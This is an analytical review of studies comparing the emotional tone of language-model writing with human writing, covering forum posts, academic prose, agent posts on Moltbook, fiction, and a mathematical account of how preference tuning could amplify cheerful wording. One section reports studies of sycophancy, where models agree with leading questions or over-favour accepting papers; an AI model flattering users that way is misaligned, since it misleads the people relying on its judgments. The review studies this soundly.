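The gap seems to be much smaller when people and models write a story together. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, published in 2026, reports an average valence of 0.004 for the model's turns and −0.089 for the people's, a difference of less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The model's tone followed the person's more closely than the person's followed the model's, which may have kept the gap small. A model continuing a gloomy passage can imitate it, whereas GPT-4 had to invent everything after the opening.

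Models show this habit even in answers a few words long. Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu's *Making Sense of “Cozy Chaos”* compared 24 models with 24 Romanian university students on tasks such as finding another way to say "childish" or completing the phrase "a sea of". One model completed it with "endless serenity", while students' answers included "broken hearts" and "unsolicited advice from that aunt". The models scored about twice as high as the students for positive tone in LIWC. The researchers also ranked all 48 sets of answers with a sentiment classifier. Models wrote 12 of the 15 most positive sets, and students wrote 12 of the 15 most negative. The students were writing in a foreign language, and students who volunteer for a creativity test may be more inclined to irony than most people. But nobody in the study was describing their own life, so polite self-presentation alone can't explain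 the models' cheerfulness.

### Academic prose

Academic writing is a good test because it gives a writer little reason to be enthusiastic. Mansfield and colleagues collected 8,290 human texts of six kinds: academic writing, news, fiction, blogs, speech, and film and television scripts. They gave about 500 words of each text to 12 models, had each model write the next 500, and compared the result with the human author's own continuation. This comparison is fairer than most because both continuations have the same beginning and subject.

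Across all six kinds of text, the GoEmotions classifier detected about twice as much approval and admiration in GPT-4o's writing as in people's. The difference was larger in academic prose.

| Writer | Approval | Admiration | Optimism | Disapproval | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.3% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 84.1% |
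| Gemma 2 27B | 21.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 0.8% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 20.1% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 73.0% |

GPT-5 mini expressed nearly twice as much approval as people, and the other three models expressed more than twice as much. The classifier labels both praise and claims that something is useful as approval. In one human example, international mobility "may, in turn, have a positive impact" on collaboration between distant inventors. In one of GPT-4o's, combining two approaches empowers "us to address the pressing environmental and engineering challenges of our time". Both count as approval, so the table doesn't capture how much more emphatic the second is.

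The shortage of disapproval is clearer in the two OpenAI models than in Llama 3 and Gemma 2, which come close to the human figure. So in academic prose the models differ from people mainly by expressing more approval, whereas in Bian and colleagues' chats they differed partly by leaving out disagreement. Models seem to behave differently when they revise people's essays, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that they add both positive and negative wording.

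### AI agents writing to one another

Moltbook, a copy of Reddit for AI agents, opened in January 2026. AI agents are programs that use a language model to act with little supervision. People register the agents and can write instructions that give them a personality, but the agents post and comment on their own schedule. Moltbook is therefore a source of recent model writing that no researcher prompted.

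*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared 73,899 posts and comments on Moltbook with 189,838 on Reddit from the same two weeks. It used five communities that exist on both sites: consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading, and "offmychest", where people confess or complain. LIWC gave the following shares of all words.

| Type of word | Moltbook posts | Reddit posts | Moltbook comments | Reddit comments |
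|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive emotion | 3.2% | 4.6% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| negative emotion | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| anger | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| sadness | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The agents on Moltbook used fewer positive words than people did, which counts against a general surplus of happy words, but they also used far fewer negative ones. Their posts had about three positive words for every negative one, compared with about one and a half in the Reddit posts. Subtracting negative words from positive ones would make the Moltbook posts look slightly happier (2.2 against 1.7), even though they had fewer positive words.

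This helps reconcile the table with Chakraborty and colleagues' finding that Moltbook is even more positive than their simulated threads. They take this as a sign that the gap in tone is "a general property of AI-generated discourse". The word counts support the narrower claim that the balance of emotions tilts the same way on Moltbook as elsewhere. Moltbook has the shortage of negative words but not the surplus of positive ones.

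Other studies of the site found much neutral writing and little anger. In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026), 54% of 3,050 posts were neutral, 37% positive and 8% negative, while comments were more often positive (49%). *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook* (2026) used a GoEmotions classifier and found mostly neutral text, with moderate amounts of joy and approval. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found happiness in 44% of posts about joining in with the community and 46% of posts about helping people, but in fewer than 15% of posts on any other theme. The happy posts included greetings and self-introductions, which are the kind of text Bombieri and colleagues asked for.

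The Moltbook data can't show what any particular model does, because Goyal and colleagues did not know which models the agents ran on. Some of the tone may also come from the owners' instructions. And 1% of the agents produced 47.7% of the text, so the averages may largely describe a few dozen agents.

### Whether newer models are less positive

The academic table suggests that the surplus may be shrinking, at least at OpenAI. Approval fell by about half between GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5 mini (August 2025). Optimism fell from eight times the human level to about three times, and admiration ended slightly below the human level.

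GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o differ in more than age. GPT-5 mini is the small version of its generation, while GPT-4o was the full-sized version of the previous one. GPT-5 mini is also a reasoning model, like the two least positive models in Bian and colleagues' chatrooms. Training on reasoning might make a model's prose drier, in which case the kind of model matters more than its age. Even GPT-5 mini showed nearly twice as much approval as people and about half as much disapproval.

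The surplus also did not start high and then decline steadily. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) found that the early ChatGPT's answers to questions were more neutral than people's. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023) found that news articles by early Llama and other models were slightly more neutral than journalists' articles, which had more fear and disgust. Because these were factual texts, we can't conclude that the same models would have written neutral personal posts. But some model-written texts already had measurably less negative emotion than people's in 2023, without an obvious surplus of joy.

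When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users protested and described the newer models as "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5 mini in 14 emotionally difficult conversations. As its title indicates, it does not attribute the complaints to a loss of empathy, and it found the newer models significantly better at recognising when a user was in danger. A model could therefore lose some of its effusive wording without becoming less attentive, though the study scored replies to distressed users and not the models' own first-person writing.

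Tests published in 2026 show large changes in related behaviour from older to newer models. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus review the same research papers and told them that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 92% of the papers, and the newer Opus 5.5 only 12%. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) asked 106 models leading questions and found that newer models are generally less inclined to agree. Compared with a neutral question, a confident "right?" raised agreement by 4 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but lowered it by 8 points with GPT-4o and by 28 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

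Both results concern judgments, and a model that has become a harsh reviewer may still describe an invented person as full of gratitude. The evidence on wording is weaker. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports sentiment scores for explanations by GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and finds that different instructions affected the three models in broadly similar ways. But the study compares the models with one another, and it examines explanations, not accounts of someone's life.

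As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared how often people and any model released in 2026 use words such as "grateful", "proud" and "excited" in personal writing. It is therefore unknown whether the surplus persists in the models people now use.

### Gratitude, pride and excitement

Most of these studies measure positive tone in general, and a text can be positive without expressing gratitude, pride or excitement. VADER, labMT, TextBlob and LIWC's tone score all combine many kinds of pleasant words into one number. In the Bangladesh study, the words that raised the score were civic ones like "freedom" and "harmony". In the film summaries, the plots were happier, but a character can get out of trouble without feeling grateful.

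The evidence for a general habit is slightly stronger for pride than for gratitude or excitement. "Proud" is prominent in Li and colleagues' Florida personas, and Dunlap and McCoy quote a life story in which Llama 3 has the speaker say "I'm proud of our history". But neither study reports how often people would use the word in the same kind of text. For "grateful" and "excited", there is no comparable evidence outside the posts that Bombieri and colleagues collected.

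Mansfield and colleagues' academic table has no figures for gratitude, pride or excitement. Figures for pride might not have helped much, because GoEmotions classifiers miss most of it. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of fiction from models at different stages of training, checked its classifier on 1,000 labelled examples, and the classifier found only one of the nine labelled as pride.

Counting the words themselves would be more reliable, and Mansfield and colleagues already have suitable texts. Their collection includes blog openings that people and 12 models each continued. Counting "grateful", "proud" and "excited" in those continuations would show whether the three words are part of the general habit or appear mostly in posts where someone says hello.

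## The case that much of the gap comes from what is compared

People are usually cheerful when they join a forum and say hello, but the same people may sound quite different when they ask strangers for help under a pseudonym. Bombieri and colleagues asked their models for something like a greeting to a forum and compared the results with many pseudonymous requests for help. A sceptic can therefore argue that much of the gap comes from comparing two kinds of writing, and that it would appear even if people had written both.

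### Greetings and requests for help

Most people don't go to these forums to introduce themselves. Bombieri and colleagues list "problem" (5.29), "advice" (4.50) and "vent" (2.78) among the distinctive words of the Reddit posts.

The mismatch is worst for r/depression, which supplied 204 of the 1,250 human posts. According to Marais's *An empirical content analysis of posts made to the r/depression subreddit*, the forum's rules in August 2024 required anyone who posted to ask for support. They restricted stories of personal success, which other members may find painful, and banned activism and messages along the lines of "it gets better". In a pinned post, preserved in a dataset on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, the moderators ask users not to write separate posts about their accomplishments, because these break the "role model" rule.

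Mixtral's post, written as a person with depression, contains praise for human resilience, a hope of reducing stigma and an assurance that readers are not alone. It would probably have broken several of these rules, and a depressed person who wrote something similar would have had to post it elsewhere. So this part of the human collection has few hopeful posts partly because the moderators keep them out.

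However, r/depression is too small to explain the whole gap. Even without its posts, VADER would rate at least about 44% of the Reddit posts as negative.

Bombieri and colleagues anticipate the objection about genre. They point out that the forums describe themselves as places to share experiences or make friends, and are not "explicitly designed as a space for venting frustrations or complaints". This reply is weak because a forum's description doesn't determine what people use it for, and r/depression requires its users to ask for support.

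The models also kept writing cheerfully when told to be a person with depression. This is better evidence, but the prompt changed only who was writing, and the text was still a public introduction. Many depressed people hide it in public, and one introducing herself to strangers might well write about self-care and hope. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models write cheerfully on every occasion or have correctly predicted how people write on this one.

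A stronger reply is that a gap remains when only the models' requests for advice are counted. One of the study's six activities was asking the community a question or for a suggestion, which is close to what many Reddit users were doing. Each model wrote 60 such posts in the role of a disabled person. Gemini, the least positive model, wrote 13 negative posts across all six activities. Even if all 13 were requests for advice, 47 of its 60 requests (78%) would be positive, compared with 47% of the Reddit posts. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure is at least 59 out of 60. These prompts also asked for an introduction, which the models may have treated as the main task. But the posts are public, so anyone could compare the models' 180 requests with the Reddit posts that ask for advice.

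*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) compared models and people in much more closely matched situations. The researchers gave nine open models real messages from X, Bluesky and the Reddit forum r/politics. Each model wrote a one-sentence reply in the style of a particular user, and the researchers compared it with replies that real users had written on the same platform. Positive emotion, affection and optimism were still among the word categories that most often separated models from people, and toxicity was one of the best clues to whether a person or a model had written a reply.

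The gap narrowed when Pagan and colleagues gave the models ten of the user's earlier replies and related posts, and in some cases extra training. On X, the number of word categories that commonly differed fell from 15–20 to 7, and only three of the nine models still showed these differences. Some of the original gap evidently arose because the models had so little information about the user they were imitating. Some models still differed from people in positive emotion on X and Bluesky, and in negative emotion on Reddit. Eight of the nine models were small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the assistants most people use.

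Genre therefore probably makes the gap in Bombieri and colleagues' study considerably larger than it would be if both sets of texts were introductions. Genre is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because people and models still differ in emotional wording when they answer the same messages.

### What the tools add to the gap

EmoLex ignores negation, which is more likely to hide some of the surplus than to create it, because every "not happy" on Reddit makes the human posts look more cheerful than they are. Some errors go the other way. A user of r/autism writes of being "not really depressed", just irritated by the entire world, and a word list still counts "depressed". Bombieri and colleagues acknowledge the problem but don't estimate how often it occurs.

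Bombieri and colleagues count surprise and anticipation as positive emotions, which inflates both the models' 81% share of positive emotions and Reddit's 31%. They found that the models' distinctive words had a higher proportion of each of the four "positive" emotions and a lower proportion of each of the four negative ones. Counting only joy and trust as positive would lower both percentages, but the models' would still be higher.

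A more serious problem is that these two percentages cover only words that had already passed a test for being more frequent on one side. If researchers select the words on which two groups differ most, the groups will look very different, even when most of their vocabulary is the same. The emotion shares for whole posts are a fairer measure, and they also show more joy in the models' posts and more anger, fear, disgust and sadness in the Reddit posts.

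The choice of sentiment tool can greatly change the size of the measured gap. In *Comparing Human and Machine Generated Text for Sentiment*, Ha and O'Donoghue (2024) ran VADER and TextBlob, which use the same scale, on answers that people and an early version of ChatGPT had given to the same questions.

| Subject | VADER: people | VADER: ChatGPT | TextBlob: people | TextBlob: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
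| Medicine | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Finance | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| General questions | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Computer science | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Whether ChatGPT's answers look more positive than people's, and by how much, depends on the tool. On average, VADER and TextBlob both rated ChatGPT more positive on three subjects and people more positive on medicine, but VADER's gaps range from 0.18 to 0.28, while TextBlob's never exceed 0.04. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, the study that first published these answers, used a classifier instead and found ChatGPT more neutral than people.

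Length probably explains part of the disagreement. ChatGPT's answers averaged 241 words and people's about 120, which would push VADER's scores for ChatGPT further from zero. The medical answers fit this explanation, since VADER gave ChatGPT more strongly negative scores there as well as more strongly positive ones. (Ha and O'Donoghue also test whether the gaps are statistically significant, but they report an identical test statistic for three of the four subjects, presumably by mistake.)

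These problems are a good reason to distrust a figure like "99.72% positive" as a measure of how cheerful a model is. They matter much less for the words "grateful", "excited" and "proud", because the distinctive-word score identifies all three as typical of the models' posts without relying on VADER or EmoLex. A different tool can't show whether people would use these words as often in an introduction, which is a question about genre.

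### Patients, film reviews and news

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models did not avoid unpleasant emotions when playing a sick person, which is evidence against a fixed habit of avoiding them. Medical schools hire actors to play patients so that students can practise interviewing them, and some now use language models instead. The researchers took 21 recorded interviews between a clinician and an actor, mostly about coughs and breathing trouble. They gave each of ten models a description of the patient and then the clinician's side of the conversation, one turn at a time. They could then compare the models' answers to 1,095 turns directly with the actors' answers. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so this is one of the more recent comparisons.

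An emotion classifier labelled the answers. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* used the same classifier on news and found nearly the opposite result.

| Emotion | Actors as patients | Models as patients | Journalists | Models writing news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69.3% | 51.0% | 52.2% | 53.7–56.6% |
| Fear | 2.6% | 9.5% | 10.8% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Disgust | 13.5% | 20.4% | 9.4% | 7.2–8.3% |
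| Sadness | 8.5% | 13.8% | 8.5% | 8.8–9.7% |

The patient figures for models are averages over all ten models, and the news figures show the range across six. In the patient role, the models' answers expressed more fear, disgust and sadness than the actors' did. Joy, surprise and anger together made up only about 5% of the models' answers.

Mixtral is the most striking case because it was also tested in Bombieri and colleagues' study, where more than 96% of the posts it wrote as disabled people were positive. When it played a patient in the other study, its share of fearful answers was about 16 percentage points higher than the actors'. The two studies used different tools, but their prompts differed far more. Bombieri and colleagues asked Mixtral to introduce itself on social media, while the other study gave it an illness and a doctor.

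Some of the extra negativity probably comes from length. The actors' answers averaged 13 words and Mixtral's averaged 90, so Mixtral's had far more room to mention something frightening. But GPT-4o's answers were slightly shorter than the actors', and its share of neutral answers still differed from theirs by 22 points.

The classifier may also be reacting to symptoms more than to feelings. In one patient description, the main complaint is a cough that brings up green or yellow "gunk". The classifier could easily label an answer about phlegm as "disgust" even if the patient mentions it calmly, which might explain why disgust was the actors' most common emotion too. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues did not check the labels against human judgments. They also compared the models with actors, who may play down fear that a real patient would show.

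Even with these problems, the study is strong evidence against the idea that models can't or won't express unpleasant emotions. It is weaker evidence of what they express when they choose the subject, because the prompt supplied the suffering. Bombieri and colleagues' prompts let the model decide what had happened that day, and the models usually chose a good day. A model could both fill an open prompt with pleasant things and overact when asked to play someone who is ill.

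In the news study, six models continued *New York Times* articles from the headline and first three words. The models (four versions of the first Llama, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B) were base models from 2023, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The differences are small, mostly between one and two percentage points. The models wrote fewer fearful, disgusted and angry paragraphs than the journalists, but more sad ones. Joy was only slightly more common, at 8.5% to 9.8% compared with 8.3% for the journalists. The comparison is also uneven, because the journalists knew the whole story and the models had only the headline and three words. In an article about a fire, for example, a model would have to invent the number of deaths or leave it out.

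Film reviews are a useful test because people write enthusiastic and scathing ones for the same audience. In *Man or Machine*, Sagi and Jabotinsky (2025) compared machine-written reviews with equivalent human ones and found that both used emotion words in similar ways. The machine-written reviews expressed more confidence and had more "positive connectives". Psycholinguists generally use that term for words that add to a point, such as "also" and "moreover", unlike "but" and "however", so having more of them doesn't necessarily indicate a happier tone. Sagi and Jabotinsky published their results as an abstract without figures, so it's hard to know how closely the use of emotion words matched.

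*An evaluation of LLMs for generating movie reviews* (2025) gave three models the subtitles and screenplays of films and compared their reviews with those of IMDb users. GPT-4o overemphasised positive emotions, Gemini 2.0 was too intense, and DeepSeek-V3 came closest to people. All three models wrote the same kind of review about the same films, so these differences suggest that tone depends on the model and not on genre alone.

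### A comparison that would settle the matter

A fair test would give people and models identical instructions that state where the text will appear, who will read it, whether the writer will be named, and how long it should be. Length matters because the sentiment tool VADER tends to give longer texts more extreme compound scores, and anonymity matters because people admit to more when nobody knows who they are.

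The test would need at least a public introduction and an anonymous request for help. A private diary entry, a complaint and a film review would also help. If the sceptic is right, people's tone will change sharply between the introduction and the request for help, and the models' tone will change in the same way. If the models have a general habit, they will be more positive than people in every genre, or at least in every genre where they choose which events to describe.

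The comparison should include two groups of people, one writing about their own lives and the other playing an invented person, as the models have to. People may well be more cheerful about an imaginary day than about their own, since an imaginary day doesn't come with real worries such as rent. If the people playing a role used "grateful" as often as the models, the gap would come from making up a life, and researchers would not need to look for a cause in how developers train models.

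A useful comparison would also give half of the writers a list of events to include, such as a late bus, a missed meeting and a dinner of eggs. If the models were more positive than people only when they could invent the day, the difference would come from their choice of events. If they were also more positive when given the list, it would come from their wording.

The test would have to be fairly large because these words are rare. Suppose that people use "grateful" once in 10,000 words and models use it twice as often. For a four-in-five chance that the distinctive-word score passes 1.96, the human texts must contain about 25 uses of the word. That requires 250,000 words of human text in each genre, or 1,250 posts of 200 words, and the same amount from each model. Detecting an eightfold difference, as in the earlier invented example for "grateful", would require far less text. More text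 would be needed if individual writers used the word repeatedly.

People should also judge the tone, without knowing who wrote which text. For posts written in the role of disabled people, some of the judges should be disabled. *HEART-felt Narratives* (2024) compared experts' ratings of personal stories with scores from LIWC and two language models. GPT-4's scores for optimistic tone and vivid emotions were closer to the experts' than LIWC's were, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. GPT-4 was clearly better only at rating how vulnerable a character seemed. Replacing the human judges with a model would therefore be unwise, especially as a model that writes too cheerfully may also rate cheerfulness differently from people.

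Several existing studies have some of these features. Pagan and colleagues matched the message, the platform and roughly the length. In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, people and a model contributed to the same stories, and the gap in tone was small. Mansfield and colleagues used people's and models' continuations of the same texts. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang and Morgenstern (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. Recruiting participants avoids the bias of forum posts, which people tend to write when something is wrong, but the study was mainly about how models misportray and flatten groups, not about emotional tone.

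College admissions essays come closest to matching people and models on prompt, audience and purpose. The data in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) include 238,892 essays by 59,723 applicants to the University of California and 101,076 essays that language models wrote for the same prompts. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) has a more recent set of 8,685 essays by applicants to three other American institutions and 1,000 by GPT-5 mini, covering five prompts. Both sets could easily be used to compare how often people and models express gratitude, pride and excitement, though neither study set out to do this.

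Applicants have good reason to sound grateful, proud and excited, and one prompt in the newer set asks what the writer learned from an experience. If the models used the three words more often than applicants even here, ordinary self-presentation would be a poor explanation for the gap, because the applicants were presenting themselves too. If the models didn't, they might still use the words more often than people do in less formal writing. The essays don't include anonymous requests for help, so testing those would require asking people and models to write them under the same instructions.

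## Whether the surplus comes from human text or from preference tuning

Differences in genre probably explain only part of the gap between models and people. The rest must come from the human text, the example answers or the raters' choices used to train the model.

### The lean in human writing

On the inheritance view, models sound cheerful because they learn from human text that is cheerful too. In 1969 Boucher and Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, which holds that people use pleasant words more than unpleasant ones. Early evidence came from small or hand-picked sets of words, so Kloumann and colleagues scored the happiness of words chosen by frequency alone. Among the 5,000 most common words in each source, the share scoring above the neutral midpoint was 78.8% in Google Books, 78.4% in the *New York Times*, 72.0% on Twitter and 64.1% in song lyrics.

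These shares include words that are barely pleasant, such as "it", which averages 5.02. Still, the lean toward pleasant words extends across the whole vocabulary and can't come from just a handful of very common happy words. Common words were hardly happier than rarer ones, even on Twitter, where the correlation between frequency and happiness was strongest (about 0.1).

A base model trained on such text should learn to write as positively as people do, but no more so. If people use "grateful" once in 10,000 words in a certain kind of post, a model that predicts those posts perfectly will use it at the same rate. The positivity of human text therefore can't by itself explain why models write more positively than people do.

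The inheritance view must therefore explain why the model's positive bias is larger than people's. One possibility is that the training text is more positive than the human posts in the comparison. Books and newspapers have a larger share of pleasant words than tweets, and probably a much larger share than r/depression. A good base model adapts to a text's genre when the opening makes it obvious. The prompt "Imagine you are a person" doesn't make the genre obvious, so the model may fall back on something closer to the average of its training text.

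Filtering could push the training text in the same direction. Before training, many developers try to remove web pages with abuse, slurs or pornography. Their filters probably also catch some ordinary anger, such as a tenant swearing about a landlord. The remaining text would then contain less hostility than people actually write. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without the filter and compare the posts that the two versions generate.

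The way a program picks words from a model's probabilities can also exaggerate a bias toward positive words. If a model gives a cheerful continuation a probability of 60% and a gloomy one 40%, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produces the cheerful one about 64% of the time. This can't explain the surplus of positive words in the posts that Bombieri and colleagues collected, because they used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

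Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, suggest a subtler way that human text could produce the surplus. People use more positive emotion words than negative ones, even though bad events usually affect them more strongly than good ones. A model that learns about feelings from text could therefore end up with a more positive picture of life than people have.

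One study asked ten models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. When each amount came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine post-trained models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash gave wins of £6 or more the highest possible rating, but rated losses of the same size only about half as strongly. People in an earlier experiment with the same design had rated gains and losses about equally. The tenth model, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, showed the same asymmetry as the post-trained models, rating a £5 win at about +41 and a £5 loss at about −32.

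This surplus over people appeared in a model that had no post-training, which supports the inheritance view. But it comes from a single base model, and Marks and Vollberg call the result preliminary. The provider withdrew the model before they could rerun it with corrected prompts, and only 62% of its 60 simulated participants showed the asymmetry. In the two models that also rated many amounts side by side, the asymmetry disappeared or reversed. The argument also explains why a model might sound more positive than people feel, whereas the surplus of "grateful" and "proud" is relative to what people write.

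Preference tuning may influence even base models. The web already contained text written by ChatGPT when Meta trained Llama 3.1, so a recent base model may have picked up some of its tone from earlier assistants. Researchers comparing base and tuned models would attribute that tone to human text.

### How preference tuning could enlarge a small preference

The rival view is that raters slightly prefer cheerful answers, and that preference tuning turns this into a strong tendency in the model. The standard mathematics of preference tuning shows how this could happen.

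Developers usually train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice. If answer A has reward r_A and answer B has reward r_B, then

```
P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))
```

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward leaves the probability unchanged. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

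Suppose raters see many pairs of posts that differ only in their endings, and they choose the grateful ending 55 times out of 100. The difference in reward is then ln(55/45), or about 0.2. An individual rater might not notice such a slight preference.

The next step is to train the writing model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started:

```
maximise:  average reward − β × D
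```

D measures how far the tuned model has moved from the original one. It is the average, over the tuned model's answers, of ln(tuned probability / original probability), which is known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The number β sets the price of moving. The best possible solution for a given prompt is

```
tuned probability = original probability × exp(reward / β) / Z
```

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

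To prove this, we write q for the right-hand side of the solution and rearrange to get reward = β × ln(q × Z / original probability). When we substitute this for the reward in the quantity to be maximised, the original probability cancels out, leaving β × ln Z minus β times the divergence of the tuned model from q. Training can't change Z, so the quantity is largest when the divergence is zero, which means the tuned model equals q.

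Suppose that 10% of the original model's posts had a grateful ending, so the odds were 1 to 9. If raters prefer grateful endings by 55 to 45, the reward bonus is about 0.2. With a β of 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, which raises them to about 0.82 to 1. The share of grateful posts rises to 45%, more than four times the original share.

The result depends heavily on β. *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) used values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with a reward model, so the upper rows of this table are plausible.

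| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of grateful endings, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |

The same arithmetic can produce a shortage. If raters dislike angry endings just as mildly, tuning with a β of 0.1 reduces them from 10% of posts to 1.5%.

The formula also shows that the two views are compatible, because tuning multiplies the original model's odds of producing an ending. With the same bonus and a β of 0.1, an ending that starts at 1% rises only to 7%, while one that starts at 50% rises to 88%. A positive tendency inherited from human text and a mild preference among raters would therefore strengthen each other.

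The percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't predict what any given model will do, because real training usually stops before reaching the best solution and developers often rescale the rewards. The mathematics also doesn't show that raters prefer grateful posts. They might, because gratitude is socially approved, or they might have no such preference.

### What reward models score highly

Reward models are trained on raters' choices, so their scores should give some idea of what raters like. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten reward models that other groups had built from Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 models. Most of the ten ranked in the top twenty of a public leaderboard in January 2025. The researchers had each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one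 word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 256,000 tokens for the models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama.

One of the Gemma-based models gave its highest scores to words like "love", "wonder", "hope", "joy" and "bliss". A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "life", "connection" and "opportunity". Christian and colleagues looked up the tokens in two emotion lexicons and found that pleasant words scored higher than unpleasant ones. In eight of the ten models, the same increase in pleasantness also raised the reward more among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones.

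The question asked for something great, so pleasant words were better answers to it. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, unpleasant words scored higher, and five of the ten models now drew finer distinctions among unpleasant words. The reward models were evidently scoring, at least in large part, how well a word answered the question. A request for a post about someone's day doesn't call for a good day or a bad one, so neither question shows which kind of post would score higher. If reward models did score personal posts as they scored answers to the first question, tuning would push a writer firmly from contentment towards delight and do much less to separate mild annoyance from fury.

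Christian and colleagues point to a possible source of bias in the way developers question raters. Developers normally ask which of two answers is better, not which is worse, and the wording of a choice affects what people attend to. If one of two holidays has both more attractions and more drawbacks, people tend to pick it when asked which they would prefer, and also when asked which they would cancel. Always asking for the better answer may therefore make reward models more sensitive to pleasant qualities than to unpleasant ones.

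The reward models also tended to give common words higher scores, all ten of them when the question asked for the best thing and seven when it asked for the worst. After Christian and colleagues adjusted for how pleasant the words were, the effect remained in only two models for "best" but in eight for "worst". They suspect that pretraining influences the scores, because developers build reward models from existing language models. If they are right, a bias towards positive words in human text could reach the writing model first through its own pretraining and again through the reward model. An increase in cheerfulness during preference tuning would then not prove that raters preferred cheerful text.

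A more informative test would use the reward models to score pairs of complete posts that differ only in whether the last sentence expresses gratitude. The average difference in score would be the bonus in the formula above. Repeating the test with pride, excitement and anger would show whether the reward is higher for particular emotions or for pleasantness in general.

### One model at four stages of training

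A more direct approach is to compare what one model writes at several stages of its training. *Narrative Flattening*, from May 2026, does this with fiction, using four versions of OLMo 32B, an open model from late 2025: the base model, the model after fine-tuning on example answers, the model after preference tuning, and the final model, which was also trained on problems with checkable answers. OLMo's preference tuning used pairs of answers directly, without a reward model, but this method aims for the same solution as the formula above.

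The researchers took 3,023 short stories published in the *New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019 and cut each one off at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through. Every version of the model wrote five continuations from each point, which were compared with the author's own ending. A classifier adapted from GoEmotions gave each sentence one label. "Conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, while "warmth" covers admiration, approval, caring, gratitude, love and joy.

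| Share of sentences | Authors | Base model | After example answers | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0% | 2.1% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| Warmth | 6.4% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
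| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |

Post-training greatly reduced conflict, to well under half the authors' level. Warmth ended slightly below their level, and the final model wrote more sad and fearful sentences than they did, so the result doesn't match the idealised positivity described in studies of personal posts. The lack of anger fits those studies well, but the model mostly wrote neutral sentences in its place. Few main characters came to a bad end in GPT-4's film summaries, which suggests that plots can also lack trouble.

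If filtering had left too little hostility in OLMo's training text, we would expect the base model to write less conflict than people do, but it wrote more than twice as much. *Narrative Flattening* suggests that emotionally intense genres make up a large share of the web.

But the base model's continuations averaged about 41 words per sentence, against 16 for the authors, and their style varied from story to story about six times as much as the authors' did. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes improbable words more likely and may have made the base model ramble. A classifier that assigns one label per sentence may well label a 41-word sentence by its strongest emotion. The 46.7% is therefore weak evidence about how much conflict the training text contains, though it makes a severe shortage unlikely.

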